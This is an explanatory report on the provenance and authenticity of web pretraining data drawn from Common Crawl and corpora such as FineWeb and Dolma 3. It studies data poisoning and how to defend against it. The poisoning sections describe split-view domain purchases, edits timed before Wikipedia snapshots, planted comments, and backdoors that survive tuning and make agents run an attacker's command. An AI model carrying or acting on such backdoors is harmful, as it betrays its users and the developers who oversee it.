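# Authenticity and provenance of web-scale pretraining data obtained from intermediaries

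## How web text reaches AI developers through intermediaries

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of text, called its pretraining data, and then tune it for use. Most of that text comes from the public web, and much of it reaches the developer through one or more intermediaries: organisations that crawl the web, teams that turn a crawl into a cleaned dataset, platforms that host the files, and brokers that sell them. Any of these intermediaries can change, drop or add text, on purpose or by accident, and so can someone who breaks into their systems.

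The largest open source of such text is Common Crawl, a US non-profit that began in 2007 and gives away its copies of web pages. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes the latest addition, which contains 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts (a host is a server name such as en.wikipedia.org). The crawler fetched the pages between 6 and 19 November, and they total 382.14 TiB (about 420 terabytes) before compression. Roughly a third of the addresses were new to the collection. According to the organisation's home page, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*, the collection holds more than 300 billion pages and grows by 3–5 billion new pages a month. The November release falls short of that rate, so even a well-meaning intermediary's summary of its own holdings needs checking against the files.

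In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), who all work at Common Crawl, trace most open training corpora to Common Crawl, along with the web portions of the training data for the GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM models. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) puts refined Common Crawl text at over 80% of the training data for GPT-3 and Llama, both now old models. Outsiders cannot give the figure for today's leading commercial models because major developers keep the origins of their data secret, as Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Tracing the Data Trail*. The Allen Institute for AI does publish its sources, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Common Crawl supplied 76.1% of the tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) in the Olmo 3 model's main pretraining mix.

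### One page into the archive

Whether a page such as the English Wikipedia article on Saturn enters Common Crawl's archive depends on which addresses its operators select. Each month, Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, automatically requests pages from a list of addresses. The operators derive this list from earlier crawls and rank it by harmonic centrality, a score that is high for sites that the rest of the web can reach in few links. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the result as a sample that includes some pages of a site but seldom all of them. Publishers can block the crawler with a file called robots.txt, and some have quarrelled with Common Crawl over the removal of pages it already holds.

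The ranking has little to do with what a model developer would want. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) examined about 5.65 million hosts and found almost no relation between how fully Common Crawl had covered a host and the share of its pages that a quality filter kept (a rank correlation of −0.08). Ostendorff estimates that each crawl misses tens of millions of pages that a classifier would rate useful for training, even though the crawler already knows their addresses. Common Crawl publishes how many known addresses it fetched from each host, so anyone who later obtains the data can count the addresses it missed. But as Paris and colleagues point out, no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never requested.

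Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, identifies itself by name to the sites it visits. Other crawlers use the same name, so Common Crawl's *CCBot* explains how a site owner can check a visitor by looking up the host name registered for its IP address. A server that can recognise CCBot can also send it a page that no human visitor gets.

When the server answers, the crawler writes the exchange into a WARC file, the standard format of web archives. A capture is the stored copy of one page as the crawler received it at one moment. Common Crawl's *Get Started* prints the capture of the Saturn article from 30 November 2024. The record gives the time of collection (14:52:51 UTC), the requested URL and the server's IP address, followed by the response with the server's headers. According to those headers, the page last changed at 10:57:28, and the copy that Wikipedia sent had been in a cache for 13,160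 seconds, or about 3 hours and 39 minutes. The headers also show that the server located the crawler in Ashburn, Virginia, so it could have tailored the page to that location.

The record differs slightly from the bytes sent over the network. Wikipedia sent 113,487 compressed bytes; the crawler unpacked them into 634,511 and noted the original figure in a header it added. Unpacking leaves the article intact, but Common Crawl cuts off captures at 5 MiB (1 MiB before March 2025). Truncated records should be marked as such, but in some crawls the mark is missing. Common Crawl's *No Truncation Indicator in WARC Records* advises suspicion of any content exactly 1,048,576 bytes long. This length check doesn't detect pages cut short by a time limit or a network fault.

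The Saturn record also contains two hashes, one of the page body and one of the whole response, including headers. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-1, the function that Common Crawl uses, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into a string of 40 hexadecimal digits that begins 2fd4e1c6. Changing "dog" to "cog" produces a string that begins de9f2c7f. Anyone who saved the first string can later tell that the sentence has changed, but not who changed it or why.

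Both hashes are stored in the same record as the page, so an employee or intruder who can rewrite the page can also replace the hashes with matching ones, and the record will look consistent. A hash exposes tampering only to someone who kept the earlier value where the tamperer could not change it.

A digital signature gives stronger protection than a hash alone. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes a signature from the secret key and the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. If Common Crawl had signed the hash of the Saturn capture, the intruder could still have swapped the page and its hash, but could not have made a matching signature without the secret key. The record in *Get Started* has no signature from Common Crawl or Wikipedia. The crawler did connect over TLS, the encryption behind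 the padlock in a browser. TLS let the crawler verify during the connection that it had reached Wikipedia's server, but it left no proof of the page's content that a third party could check afterwards.

Finding one page among the billions in Common Crawl requires an index. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, describes looking up a technical specification on w3.org. The user reverses the host name to form a sorting key, org,w3)/tr/xml, and searches a master list that points into 300 alphabetical index files. After about 33 comparisons, the search reaches a line containing the capture time, the name of the WARC file, the record's position and length in that file, and the page's SHA-1 hash. A developer can then download only that record. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes using this method to obtain the Turkish pages of recent crawls for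 a Turkish model. The index also provides a modest safeguard, since if someone altered only the WARC file, the hash there would not match the one in the index. The safeguard is modest because the same organisation publishes both and stores them in the same place.

### From the archive to a corpus

A developer wants plain text, but the Saturn capture is mostly markup. Common Crawl extracts the text itself and publishes it as WET files, alongside WAT files that hold headers and links. The WET text of the Saturn article opens with "Jump to content", "Main menu" and "move to sidebar". Because of leftovers like these, many dataset makers, including those of *MoganBert-TR*, go back to the WARC files and run a different extractor. Until November 2016, the conversion to WET also mishandled pages in character encodings other than UTF-8, according to Common Crawl's *Charset Detection Bug in WET Records*.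 The WARC files still held the original pages, but someone with only the WET text would have had no intact copy to compare it with.

Many captures contain little text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) covers 194.9 billion captures from January 2019 to August 2026, and only 58% of them yielded 500 characters or more. For captures with more text, the result depends heavily on the extraction tool. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common extractors (resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText) over the same captures and put the output through the same filters. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, 61% passed with only one. jusText generally drops tables, so the Saturn article would lose its physical data. The team then trained models with 7 billion parameters on mixes in which a fifth of the text came from pages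 with tables, and tested them on questions about tables. The scores were 11.9 with resiliparse's text, 3.7 with trafilatura's and 1.6 with jusText's. The choice of extractor can therefore make a model worse at such questions even when nobody meant to exclude tables.

After extraction the dataset maker filters and deduplicates, and most of the web disappears. *Olmo 3* gives the counts for Dolma 3, the Allen Institute's corpus:

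| Stage of the web pipeline | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text from 104 crawls, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After rules on address, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
| After cutting of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

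About one document in eighty reaches the model. When the pipeline removes near copies, it keeps only the document with the latest crawl date from each cluster of near-identical documents. If a mirror site carries Wikipedia's Saturn article with a few words changed, and the crawler visited the mirror after Wikipedia, the pipeline can keep the mirror's version and discard Wikipedia's. The retained text doesn't show that another version was removed.

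Some steps rewrite text instead of dropping it. *Dolma* (2024), on the institute's earlier corpus, describes a filter that masks e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and removes any page with six or more of them. It also says that failed downloads may have unintentionally left out a negligible portion of Common Crawl.

Dataset makers can add material too, and usually do so openly, as when the Allen Institute mixed academic papers and program code into Dolma 3. A secret addition to the web portion would be harder to spot, and how hard depends on what the maker records with each document. FineWeb, a corpus from the company Hugging Face, keeps each page's address, crawl date and WARC file path. A sceptical user can fetch the original capture, run the same extractor and filters (Hugging Face has published the code) and compare the result with the text in FineWeb. This works for one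 suspicious record or a few thousand, but checking every record would amount to rebuilding the corpus.

Four derived corpora come up often. Google researchers built C4 from a single crawl, and Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined it in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) introduced FineWeb, and *DataComp-LM* (2024) introduced DCLM, whose unfiltered base is DCLM-Pool. Dolma 3 is the most recent of the four.

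| Corpus | Crawls used | Extraction | Size | Described in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (English) | April 2019 | Common Crawl's WET text | 365 million documents, 156 billion tokens | Dodge and colleagues |
| FineWeb, first release | 96 crawls | trafilatura | 15 trillion tokens | *The FineWeb Datasets* |
| DCLM-Pool | all before 2023 | resiliparse | 200 billion documents, 240 trillion tokens | *DataComp-LM* |
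| Dolma 3 Mix, web part | 104 crawls to the end of 2024 | resiliparse | 3.15 billion documents, 4.51 trillion tokens | *Olmo 3* |

These corpora also draw on one another. For the crawls that DCLM-Pool covers, the Allen Institute reused the DCLM team's extracted text where it could instead of extracting it again. The Saturn article can thus pass from Wikipedia through Common Crawl, the DCLM team, the Allen Institute and a hosting platform before a developer downloads it, with each of these four intermediaries working from what the previous holder supplied.

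### Hosts, lists of links and brokers

Amazon hosts Common Crawl's own files in its cloud under a sponsorship programme. Many derived corpora are on Hugging Face's public platform, where any user can publish a dataset. The host of a dataset may have had no part in making it. Google released scripts for recreating C4 but not the corpus itself. Running the scripts cost thousands of dollars, so Dodge and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute, put a copy online. Anyone who downloads that copy is trusting the institute as well as Google's scripts.

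A host, or anyone with the password to the dataset's account, can replace files. How much of this a visitor can see depends on the version history. The page for Hugging Face's *fineweb-2*, the multilingual counterpart to FineWeb, lists only four entries. One label shows that the owners "super-squashed" the branch at version 2.1.0, which folded its earlier history into a single entry. This is routine housekeeping, but later visitors can't see the steps that led to the present files. FineWeb's makers keep its old versions in separate branches and publish a changelog, which records six more crawls in July 2025. Another user has uploaded a copy of FineWeb's description to Hugging Face, including the changelog, so a familiar description doesn't prove whose files accompany it.

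The name "FineWeb" does not identify a single fixed dataset. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) gives its size as more than 18.5 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion at first release. Developers also remove text from it. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) removed every site that had opted out of popular AI crawlers, applying the opt-outs retroactively to crawls back to 2013.

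Some intermediaries supply links instead of content. LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion images with captions, is a list of links, and each developer downloads the images from the original sites. The list's makers do not control the images, so the owner of an address can replace the image there at any time. Unless the list includes hashes of the images, a developer cannot tell whether a downloaded image is the one the makers saw. It is also hard to trace which models have used the list. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) recount in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that after the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, nobody could list all the image generators derived from it.

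Brokers gather data from others and sell or license it under contract. A broker's customer may be the only outsider who ever sees the files, whereas an open crawl has thousands of users who might notice a discrepancy. The customer also knows only what the broker chooses to disclose about the files' history. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that a vendor may change its cleaning procedures, or a crawling service its deduplication, without notice. The change then enters the buyer's dataset undetected unless the buyer recorded the state of the source on the day of purchase.

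### Authentic and true

Archivists have built a theory on authenticity, the quality of being what something purports to be. It consists of identity and integrity. Identity means the facts that distinguish a record: who made it, when, in what context and as part of what body of material. Integrity means being complete and unaltered in every respect that matters, and for web text, what matters depends on how the text will be used. Unpacking the compressed Saturn page changed every byte in transit but nothing that a reader would care about, whereas an extractor that drops the page's tables has damaged it for one purpose and perhaps not for another.

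Hashes help show whether text has been altered, but its authorship is often harder to establish because a web address and a date do not identify the writer. The website that contributed the most text to C4 is patents.google.com. More than a tenth of its patents in C4 come from offices that require filing in a language other than English. Dodge and colleagues therefore conclude that translation software produced much of the English text in those patents, in some cases from scans that another program had already misread.

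Lineage is the step-by-step record of the sources and operations that produced a piece of data, such as the capture, the extractor, and the filters in the order they were applied. Hohensinner and colleagues distinguish it from provenance, which they use to mean only the data's origin. A WET record contains one part of the lineage, the identifier of the WARC record its text came from, and FineWeb's file paths are another. Cesarano and Monperrus find that current software records lineage only in part.

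Reliability, finally, is the trustworthiness of a record as a statement of fact, and authenticity does not guarantee it. Suppose an editor had changed the Saturn article at 10:57 on that November morning to say that the planet has no rings, and another editor had corrected it at 15:00. The crawler captured the page at 14:52, so it would have copied the false claim. The capture would be complete and correctly dated, every hash would match, and any signature would verify. The copy in the corpus would therefore be authentic even though its claim about Saturn was false.

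## Poisoned pages that reach training corpora through crawls

In the Saturn example, the false claim about the planet's rings entered the archive by chance, but someone could plant such a claim on purpose. Poisoning means placing material in training data to make the resulting model misbehave. The aim may be a general slant, such as a preference for one car maker over another, or a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so a developer can test a backdoored model at length without noticing the backdoor.

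Early research mostly assumed that an attacker could alter the training data, and studied the resulting damage. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could insert poisoned data, and found two routes that require no break-in or inside help.

### Swapped images and timed edits

Split-view poisoning exploits datasets, such as LAION-5B, that contain image links and captions instead of the images themselves. Some of the linked domains expire after the dataset is compiled. Anyone who buys an expired domain controls what later downloaders receive from it, while the captions in the dataset stay the same. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, an older dataset of about 400 million images, would have cost no more than $60 a year.

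Much smaller shares can do damage. Carlini and colleagues simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each picture they wanted a model to misread, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The image-recognition model they trained on this copy gave 60% of those pictures the chosen false label. To find out whether people still downloaded such lists, the team bought lapsed domains listed in ten datasets and answered every request with an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier attacks and found none.

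Frontrunning poisoning concerns text more directly. Wikipedia asks developers to use its periodic snapshots instead of crawling the live site. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random moment seldom ends up in a snapshot. In 2022, however, the snapshot software copied articles in a predictable order and at a steady pace, so researchers could estimate to within about half an hour when it would reach most articles. From that and 18 months of editing history, they calculated that an attacker who timed edits to the snapshot could have got malicious text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. In other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker below these estimates.

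Hashes in the list stop the split-view attack completely, provided the downloader discards every image that doesn't match. The makers of six datasets began publishing such hashes after the team alerted them. But the check can also discard a lot of usable data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, even though they had probably changed for harmless reasons such as resizing.

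A hash does not protect against frontrunning, because the snapshot is an accurate copy of what Wikipedia showed when it was taken. The team instead proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. It estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

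Neither defence works well for Common Crawl. Nobody holds a trusted earlier copy of the whole web, no group of editors reviews it, and an ordinary page can change completely between two visits for innocent reasons.

Reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy objected that the attacks work only where standard integrity checks are absent, and so expose no new flaw. The authors replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks, and that three more had appeared without hashes since they first published their warning. Both sides have a point about split-view poisoning, because the remedy was well known but hardly anyone used it. The objection does not apply well to frontrunning, because an integrity check would have found nothing wrong with the poisoned snapshot.

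### How little poison is enough

Researchers used to state the amount of poison an attack needs as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. This made poisoning large models seem impractical, because they train on so much text that most attackers could not supply 0.1% of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tests whether the percentage or the number of poisoned documents matters.

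The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also varied the amount of clean text somewhat and ran every set-up three times, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to create a crude backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input. To measure success, the researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output, a score of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 points meant the text was visibly garbled.

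The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 points. The largest model was no better protected than the smallest, even though it saw over 20 times as much clean text and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. At the traditional poisoning rate of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

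Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. They did not test whether either backdoor survives the tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant, and their largest model is small by current standards. If 250 poisoned documents are also enough for larger models, developers will have to check more text as training sets grow, while attackers will need no more documents than before. In the web part of the Dolma 3 training mix, 250 documents would be one in about 12.6 million, so an auditor who read 100,000 documents at random would have less than a 1% chance of finding one.

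In a later paper, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether tuning removes the effect of the poison. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb with up to 0.1% poison. They then tuned the models on clean data in three stages, turning them into agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

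The backdoor survived, and it was stronger in the larger models. The team tried two kinds of trigger and counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. With the more effective trigger and the full dose of poison, attacks on the finished agents succeeded for 13% of test prompts at the smallest model size, 52% at the middle size and 93% at the largest. With the other trigger, the figures were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never ran the command, and they did as well on ordinary tests as agents trained on clean data.

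However, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the corpus, which by their figures is about half a million documents, far more than 250. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, in a single run with the weaker trigger, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. The experiment shows that a backdoor from pretraining can survive tuning, but leaves open whether 250 documents would be enough to plant one that does.

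A developer who discovers a backdoor after training has no reliable way to remove it. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report on a multi-year programme by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, to detect and remove backdoors in finished models. The programme produced useful detection methods for smaller models, but traditional methods proved computationally infeasible for large language models, and complete removal remained an unsolved problem. It is therefore important to keep poisoned data out of training, but Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet public datasets fully.

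### Comments on ordinary pages

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. They looked for a way to get poisoned text into training data through the rest of the web. Many sites let strangers post comments, and a crawler stores the comments along with the page. To estimate how often such text would reach a finished corpus, the team devised a method called HALFLIFE, which multiplies three probabilities: that a page takes comments, that a comment survives text extraction, and that the page then survives filtering.

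The team took 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl by Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them. It replaced those comments with test passages averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the extractor and filters used for Dolma 3. It made the replacements only in the stored copies and posted nothing on real sites.

| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
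| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page survives the filters | 5.5% |
| All three steps (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) | 0.13% |

Filters then remove most of the extracted pages. Rules on features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, a test for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained. These filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a comment is more likely to pass if it appears on a well-written article.

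An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Only about 6,500 of those would have comments, which reduces the labour involved. Graf and colleagues judge that automated commenting could handle this volume. They also note that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but the comparison holds only if the attacker reaches every page with comments in the entire crawl.

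The estimate of 190,000 pages is probably too low, because a page that displays comments may not accept new ones from everyone. In a separate tally of 372,883 pages with comment systems, the team found that only 84,429 (23%) let visitors post without an account. If that share applied to the sample, an attacker without accounts would have to try more than 800,000 pages. The simulation also started from pages that the crawler had already stored. On the live web, a moderator might delete the comment before the crawler came, or the crawler might not return to that page.

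Combining HALFLIFE with the 250-document result is also a problem because the two studies were designed differently. The 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total, whereas 250 comments would come to about 9,400 words. In their own training runs, Graf and colleagues set the dose as a share of tokens, and the smallest they tried was 0.001%. For their largest model, that is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At a success rate of 0.13%, getting that many comments into a corpus would take nearly 8 million pages. Smaller doses may also work, but the figure of 190,000 pages is evidence only that poisoned comments can reach a corpus, and is of little use for estimating what it would take to change a model.

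Advertising networks also put strangers' text on other people's pages, but they are probably not a route for poisoning text corpora. Using the same method, the team examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's captures and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run them. The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most advertisements now appeared, but inside separate frames that a text extractor cannot read, and none of the readable text in the slots came from an advertiser.

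Graf and colleagues trained five models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, to see how planted comments affect a model. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the chosen company than to the same answer with the names swapped. The table gives the increase in this rate over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points, when 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned.

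| Model size (parameters) | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the slant was about equally strong at every model size. Clean tuning removed most of it, and removed more in the larger models, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Hu and colleagues planted a specific action tied to a trigger and counted any success in 32 attempts, whereas Graf and colleagues planted a mild opinion without a trigger and measured an average tendency. The tuning also differed. Tuning may weaken opinions that affect everyday answers but not a behaviour that its examples never involve, though neither experiment tested this. For now, developers can't assume that a larger model is either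 more or less vulnerable.

Graf and colleagues suggest that dataset makers treat comments separately from the main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, and compare captures of the same page over time to see what strangers have added. All three measures depend on knowing who wrote which part of a page. A capture records the site's address, but the site's owner may have written only the article.

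### Crawler traps and deliberate errors in the archive

The evidence so far comes from experiments and calculations, but Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, looked for deliberately bad pages that had actually reached training corpora. Opponents of AI have built several tools to frustrate crawlers. Crawler traps such as Nepenthes waste a crawler's time by serving it an endless maze of generated pages. The Poison Fountain service generates text and code containing deliberate errors, which site owners can set up their servers to pass to AI crawlers.

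The team, mostly from the CISPA security research centre in Germany, collected eight addresses of such tools that people had disclosed on Reddit. It looked them up in Common Crawl's index for the first six months of 2026 and read the stored pages to confirm what they were. Three of the addresses had supplied 564 distinct documents: 495 from the Nepenthes maze, 55 from a trap built by a blogger, and 14 from Poison Fountain. The team excluded another 4,353 documents from sites belonging to the developer of a different trap, because no Reddit post in its data had disclosed those sites.

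All three addresses belong to the tools' own developers. Common Crawl had no record of the one independently run copy of Poison Fountain on the list. The count therefore shows that such output gets into the archive, but not what happens when ordinary site owners install the tools. Although 564 exceeds the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues, it doesn't establish that the archive holds a dangerous amount of poison, because those 250 documents all taught one behaviour with one trigger, whereas most of the 564 are aimless nonsense. The team trained no models on the material, so its effect is unknown.

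Zhang and colleagues searched the parts of FineWeb that come from two 2025 crawls, more than 443 million documents, and found one page from the Nepenthes maze. It contains phrases such as "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. The two crawls held 36 captures of the maze, so the filters or some other step removed nearly all of them.

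Errors in fluent text are much harder to filter out than nonsense. Researchers collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and checked 322 of them by hand. Of these, 66.5% contained at least one invented fact, misused programming function or break in logic. The researchers then ran the code through the filters of StarCoder2, a public pipeline for preparing training code. The filters kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. After filtering, 65.2% of the hand-checked code was still defective. StarCoder2 draws on code repositories, not web crawls, so this result describes what would happen if someone uploaded the code to a repository.

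For text, the outcome varied with the pipeline. The table gives the share of documents that survived each one.

| Text | FineWeb filters | C4 filters | DCLM filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes (imitating web text) | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

DCLM's filters removed most of Poison Fountain's false documentation, but they also discarded 99.8% of genuine documentation. FineWeb's filters kept a larger share of the false documentation than of the genuine documentation. Pipelines like these filter text by features such as language, length, repetition and style, which don't change when a well-written sentence contains a wrong date.

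The weakness extends beyond one service. When Zhang and colleagues ran poisoned examples from three published attacks through the filters, the examples passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for the clean originals. Six language models given the same instructions as human annotators for checking documents agreed with them only moderately at best. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human verdicts, while the humans scored 0.92 among themselves. Better models may well close that gap for errors of fact, but a document that expresses a slanted opinion, or that is harmless except in combination with 249 others, contains no factual error to find.

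### Tampered data and authentic malicious data

Authentication can catch an attack only if something in the chain differs from what it is presented as. It can catch split-view poisoning, because the image that is downloaded differs from the one the list's makers saw. It can also catch changes that an intruder or a careless employee makes to stored captures or to corpus files on a sharing platform. It cannot catch the other routes in this section, because they use genuine pages.

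| Route | What the developer receives | Does a trusted hash expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped content behind a listed link | Something other than what the list's makers saw | Yes |
| Alteration of stored files | Something other than what the crawler or dataset maker saved | Yes, if the hash was out of the intruder's reach |
| Edit timed before a snapshot | An accurate copy of a page that was briefly bad | No |
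| Planted comment | An accurate copy of a page with a stranger's text on it | No |
| Crawler trap or poisoning service | An accurate copy of what the site chose to send | No |

A digital signature would not help in the last three rows, just as it would not help with the false claim about Saturn's rings. For example, the operator of a crawler trap could sign every page of the maze.

When a lapsed domain changes owners, a crawler can capture its pages intact while the address misleads developers about who wrote them. Suppose a hospital lets its domain name lapse, a stranger buys it, and Common Crawl captures the stranger's medical advice the next month. The address is correct, but a developer who trusts it because a hospital used to own it will attribute the advice to the wrong author. A hash of the older page would show only that the page has changed, as most pages do. The domain's registration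 record is more useful because it can show when the domain was bought. Carlini and colleagues used these purchase dates when they searched for signs of past attacks.

Records of origin also help with authentic malicious data once someone has identified its source. Poison Fountain generates a new response to every request, so a list of hashes of known bad documents would miss the next one. Zhang and colleagues found its output through the addresses in Common Crawl's records. They confirmed the origin of the Nepenthes page in FineWeb by matching its timestamp, to the second, with a capture in Common Crawl. A developer whose corpus retains addresses and timestamps can remove every page from a disclosed trap in one pass. If an intermediary has stripped out this metadata, the developer can only examine the text.

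## Changes to web collections that their users are not told about

The organisation that holds a web collection can change its contents, often without changing its name. Two developers who both report training on the same Common Crawl release or Hugging Face dataset may therefore have used different text without knowing it.

What a later user sees depends on what changed:

| Change | What a later user sees |
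|---|---|
| Someone edits stored files | The usual file names and capture dates, with different content |
| The holder withdraws items | A failed download, or nothing unusual if the holder also updates the index |
| The holder hides index entries | A search with no results, although the pages are still in the files |
| The crawler's rules change | Sites missing from new crawls, as if they had closed or blocked the crawler |
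| The owner of a hosted dataset revises it in place | The same dataset name, with text that depends on the day of download |

A developer who kept an earlier copy of a collection, or its hashes, can find edits, withdrawals and revisions by checking the current files against them. Comparing files doesn't reveal hidden index entries, because the files stay the same. It also does little to reveal changed crawl rules, because every crawl is a new collection and pages come and go between crawls even when the rules stay the same.

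### Publishers' articles in Common Crawl

The New York Times asked Common Crawl in July 2023 to remove the articles it had already collected. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the newspaper said these made up at least 16 million records. That November, a Times spokesperson told Business Insider that Common Crawl had complied. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders in Denmark, made a similar request in July 2024. That December, Common Crawl's attorney replied that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed". Other publishers who kept asking were told that removal was 50, then 70, then 80 per cent complete.

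These dates come from PPC Land, a marketing news site, in its account of an investigation that Alex Reisner published in The Atlantic on 4 November 2025. Reisner found that the archive still held large quantities of articles from the Times, the Danish publishers and others. The storage system records when each file last changed, and none of the content files appeared to have changed since 2016. Common Crawl has released new files many times since then, so this presumably means that nobody had rewritten a file after its release.

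Reisner also tested the search page on Common Crawl's website, the only way for someone without technical skills to check what the archive holds. A search for nytimes.com returned "no captures" for every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contain Times articles. More than 1,000 other domains produced the same false result for several crawls. Most belonged to publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and The Atlantic itself. At least one publisher had used the search page to check on its request and concluded that its articles were gone.

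Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), denying that the organisation had lied to publishers. He wrote that WARC files are immutable and that editing them after publication would break their integrity. Common Crawl therefore leaves the old files alone, filters a publisher's addresses out of later crawls, and makes the earlier captures inaccessible through its public tools and indexes. He added that the search tools are meant for efficient searching, and that a "no captures" result reflects how Common Crawl generates its indexes, which may not match what it stores.

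Both sides agree that the articles are still in the files, but they disagree about whether Common Crawl misled anyone. Skrenta wrote that nobody there had ever called the removal work complete, which fits the attorney's letter. But the attorney also wrote that half of the Danish material was already gone from "the data archive", which is hard to reconcile with files that nobody can edit. Perhaps the percentages counted addresses hidden from the index. Reisner asked where the percentages came from, and Skrenta did not answer.

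Immutability is also more a policy than a technical limit. A WARC file is an ordinary file, and whoever controls the storage can write a new version with one record left out. This would be laborious because the index gives each record's position within its file. Removing a record shifts all the later ones, so Common Crawl would have to correct their index entries too. Removing a large publisher's articles would probably mean rewriting many thousands of files. In its terms of use, Common Crawl reserves the right to remove any crawled content at any time and for any reason.

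The files did not change, so every hash taken before the dispute would still match, but the index no longer described what the files contained. A developer who selects pages through the filtered index, much as *MoganBert-TR* selected Turkish ones, gets a corpus without the hidden publishers, while one who processes whole WARC files gets those publishers' articles. Both can truthfully name the same crawl as their source. A developer would not notice the difference from the size of the collection either, since 16 million records are only about 0.005% of the more than 300 billion pages that Common Crawl holds.

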